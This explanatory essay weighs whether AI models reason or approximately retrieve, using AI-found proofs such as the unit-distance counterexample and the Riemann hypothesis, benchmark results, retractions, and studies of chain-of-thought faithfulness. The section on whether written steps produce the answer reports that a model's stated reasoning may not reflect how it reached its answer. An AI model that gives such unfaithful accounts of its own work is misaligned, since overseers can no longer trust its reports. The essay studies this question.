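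The model replaced the grid with larger number systems called number fields, whose size mathematicians measure by their degree. Suppose that a field of degree 2f supplies A^f points, each with about B^f neighbours at distance 1. With n = A^f, the number of pairs is about

½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + log B/log A)

The exponent does not contain f, so it does not change as the fields and the sets of points get larger. It is above 1 whenever B is above 1. If A were 1,000 and B were 2 (invented values), the exponent would be 1.10.

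The hard part is finding fields of ever higher degree in which A stays bounded and B stays above 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace the main ingredients to earlier mathematicians. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides the fields, and work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna shows how to control the behaviour of prime numbers in them. An argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh then produces enough numbers at distance 1 from zero.

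### Who checked the proof, and what was new in it

According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney were the first to verify its proof. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, then wrote a shorter and more general version. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people used another OpenAI program to improve the exposition. A later project translated the 18-page proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

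A defender of the copying claim can point out that most of the ingredients had already been published. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, complains that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. She notes that a person who left out this work would seem not to have known about it, but the model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit. Mathematicians had done this in neighbouring subjects, such as packing spheres and designing error-correcting codes, but not for unit distances. Sawin explains that it was easy to miss because extending Erdős's grid in the natural way to any single field gives exactly his old result, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing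 the degree, but found the idea daunting and made no progress.

So the corpus contained the parts but, as far as anyone knows, not the proof. This rules out copying a whole solution in this case. The model may still have adapted a plan from sphere packing, which is also a common way for people to find proofs.

The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat what is most frequent in their training data. Erdős consistently believed that his conjecture was true, and most experts probably agreed. A model that presented the usual opinion as correct should have tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's chain of thought, found that the model spent a large majority of it looking for a counterexample.

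The proof is also evidence about the logic claim, because a proof fails if any essential step doesn't follow. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would write a correct proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Repeated attempts can make up for some mistakes, but only if the model is already right about nearly every step.

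The mathematicians disagree about how strongly the result supports claims about a model's general ability. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. In this case, a few hints might have helped an expert a great deal: to look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try fields of increasing degree. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture would have needed many more.

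Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Tsimerman warns that a proof always looks more obvious in hindsight. Gowers would have recommended the result for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and expects AI to produce solutions soon that are harder to dismiss.

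### Success rates and corrections

Wood also points out that one success doesn't show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the published proof is a selected case. Trials whose failures are also published give a better idea of how often models succeed.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test made up of ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research. According to Liu, experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system. Aletheia did much worse on Erdős problems, solving four open ones by itself in a study of 700.

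Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 problems that had no known solution in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt per problem, a budget of $300, 72 hours and an offline collection of mathematics papers, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

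With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. The table covers all its attempts at those five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

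Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck can't explain those two results. It never solved 63 other problems. The attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the scores, because a Lean proof has to derive any result that the language's library lacks. The Lean version of the unit-distance proof ran to 1.2 million lines.

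In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a formula changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it can never turn two different lists into the same one. The counterexample is a formula for lists of three numbers that meets this condition but does turn two different lists into the same one. Such a formula is much easier to check than to find, and Liu reports that others verified it within a day using Isabelle, a proof-checking program. The counterexample disproves the conjecture for lists of three or more numbers, but the question is still open for lists of two, the case experts care about most.

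OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far larger and much less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9 per cent, but a family may cover several problems and some proofs may be wrong.

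Corrections began the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and it revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

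Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had one by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Liu reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking system he helped to develop, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. He has an interest in that result, and a mistake in a proof doesn't always make its conclusion false.

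While working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it on 20 November. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that this is far too long for a person to check. On 21 November, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others.

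The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof is strong evidence that work with a language model can produce mathematics that was not in any training data. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge took part. He wrote, however, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

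An unpublished solution can also reach a model. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had followed ideas from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied it, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. Outsiders can't settle such disputes while companies keep their training data private. This doubt doesn't apply to Epoch's test in the same way, because those 68 problems had no known solution.

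### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Kambhampati and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, both accept that the unit-distance proof is a real achievement, but they disagree about how the model found it. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is still approximate retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog your memory. The words need not describe reasoning, as long as they make the right continuation more likely. Bubeck said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its chain of thought. However, OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

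Several experiments have tested whether the steps a model writes before its answer matter. In 2025, Kambhampati's group trained small models to find paths through mazes. Some learned from correct search steps, and others from steps that were wrong or irrelevant to the maze. The irrelevant steps did not make the models worse at finding paths. Models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave a correct path.

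In 2024, researchers at New York University found that a small model could solve two artificial tasks with a row of dots in place of a chain of thought, but only after special training. Extra tokens can therefore help by letting a network do more computation. However, writing asterisks did not help GPT-4, which had no such training, to decode ciphers.

A third study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading open reasoning models on mathematics questions. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of them hardly lowered the scores. This is evidence that not every line in a chain of thought contributes to the answer. But a person's working can also include steps that don't affect the answer, such as a second check of a correct sum. The remaining 40 to 70 per cent of the models' steps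 had more than a minimal effect.

None of these experiments used a model that has solved a well-known open problem. The experiments show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the written steps produced it, so Bubeck can't establish how the model found its proof by pointing to its chain of thought alone. They also don't show that the answer came from retrieval, because a network could calculate without writing the calculation down, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59.

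### The "Illusion of Thinking"

Apple researchers published the best-known evidence against reasoning models in a 2025 paper, "The Illusion of Thinking". They tested models from early that year, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, even when the researchers gave the models the algorithm for the solution.

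Critics replied that some of the longest answers would have exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also said it would be interesting to revisit the experiment, so his explanation still needs testing. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, has published results similar to Apple's.

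A sudden collapse is less informative than it looks. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table shows how often a model would solve the whole puzzle if it followed the right procedure but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each move wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model that retrieved stored solutions would also fail on long puzzles, because few people write out 4,095 moves, so the collapse alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of model. It does show that the models Apple tested could not reliably apply a known procedure at every length, which ordinary software can do.

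### What approximate retrieval still predicts

Kambhampati's hypothesis is useful only if some result would count against it. Earlier versions of it made clear predictions, and some have failed, since reasoning models have solved many disguised block puzzles and scrambled competition problems.

The unit-distance proof is also hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's 2024 claim that models cannot plan or check their own work by themselves. Bubeck says the model used only its own chain of thought, with no proof checker to correct it. Kambhampati's milder point, that nothing guarantees a model's answer is correct, still holds, as the three withdrawn manuscripts show. Proof checkers also played a large part in other successes, such as the Riemann proof and Epoch's test.

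His current version still predicts that models begin to fail on problems longer than those their training covered. He calls this limit the "inference horizon" and thinks that Apple's puzzles exposed it. The prediction is testable only if somebody states the limit beforehand. If people explain every success on longer problems by saying that the new model's horizon has moved, no success can count against the hypothesis. With an open model, researchers could find the longest worked examples of a task in its training data and then test it on problems twice as long. Companies don't publish the training data needed for this test for the models that have solved open problems.

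Finding a precedent for every step of a model's proof would not settle whether the model only repeats its training data, because precedents could also be found for every step of most human proofs. Retraining the model without any texts about the number fields used in the unit-distance proof would not settle it either, because the new model would probably fail, but so would a mathematician who had never heard of those fields.

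A more revealing experiment would retrain the model with the textbooks on number fields but without the papers that apply number fields to sphere packing and codes. The retrained model should find the counterexample much less often if the original adapted a plan from those papers, and about as often if the original worked out what the theory implies. OpenAI already has a baseline, because it has measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. Training a model of that size again would be very expensive, and nobody appears to have tried it.

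Without such a test, "approximate retrieval" could come to mean whatever the models do. If it includes picking an idea from a distant field, adapting it to a new problem and writing a valid proof, it predicts the same results as reasoning. Bubeck's description has the same weakness unless he specifies what a model that reasons like a person would do differently. For example, changing an important intermediate result should change the conclusions that depend on it. Researchers can test that on open models now, but only OpenAI can test it on the model that found the unit-distance proof.
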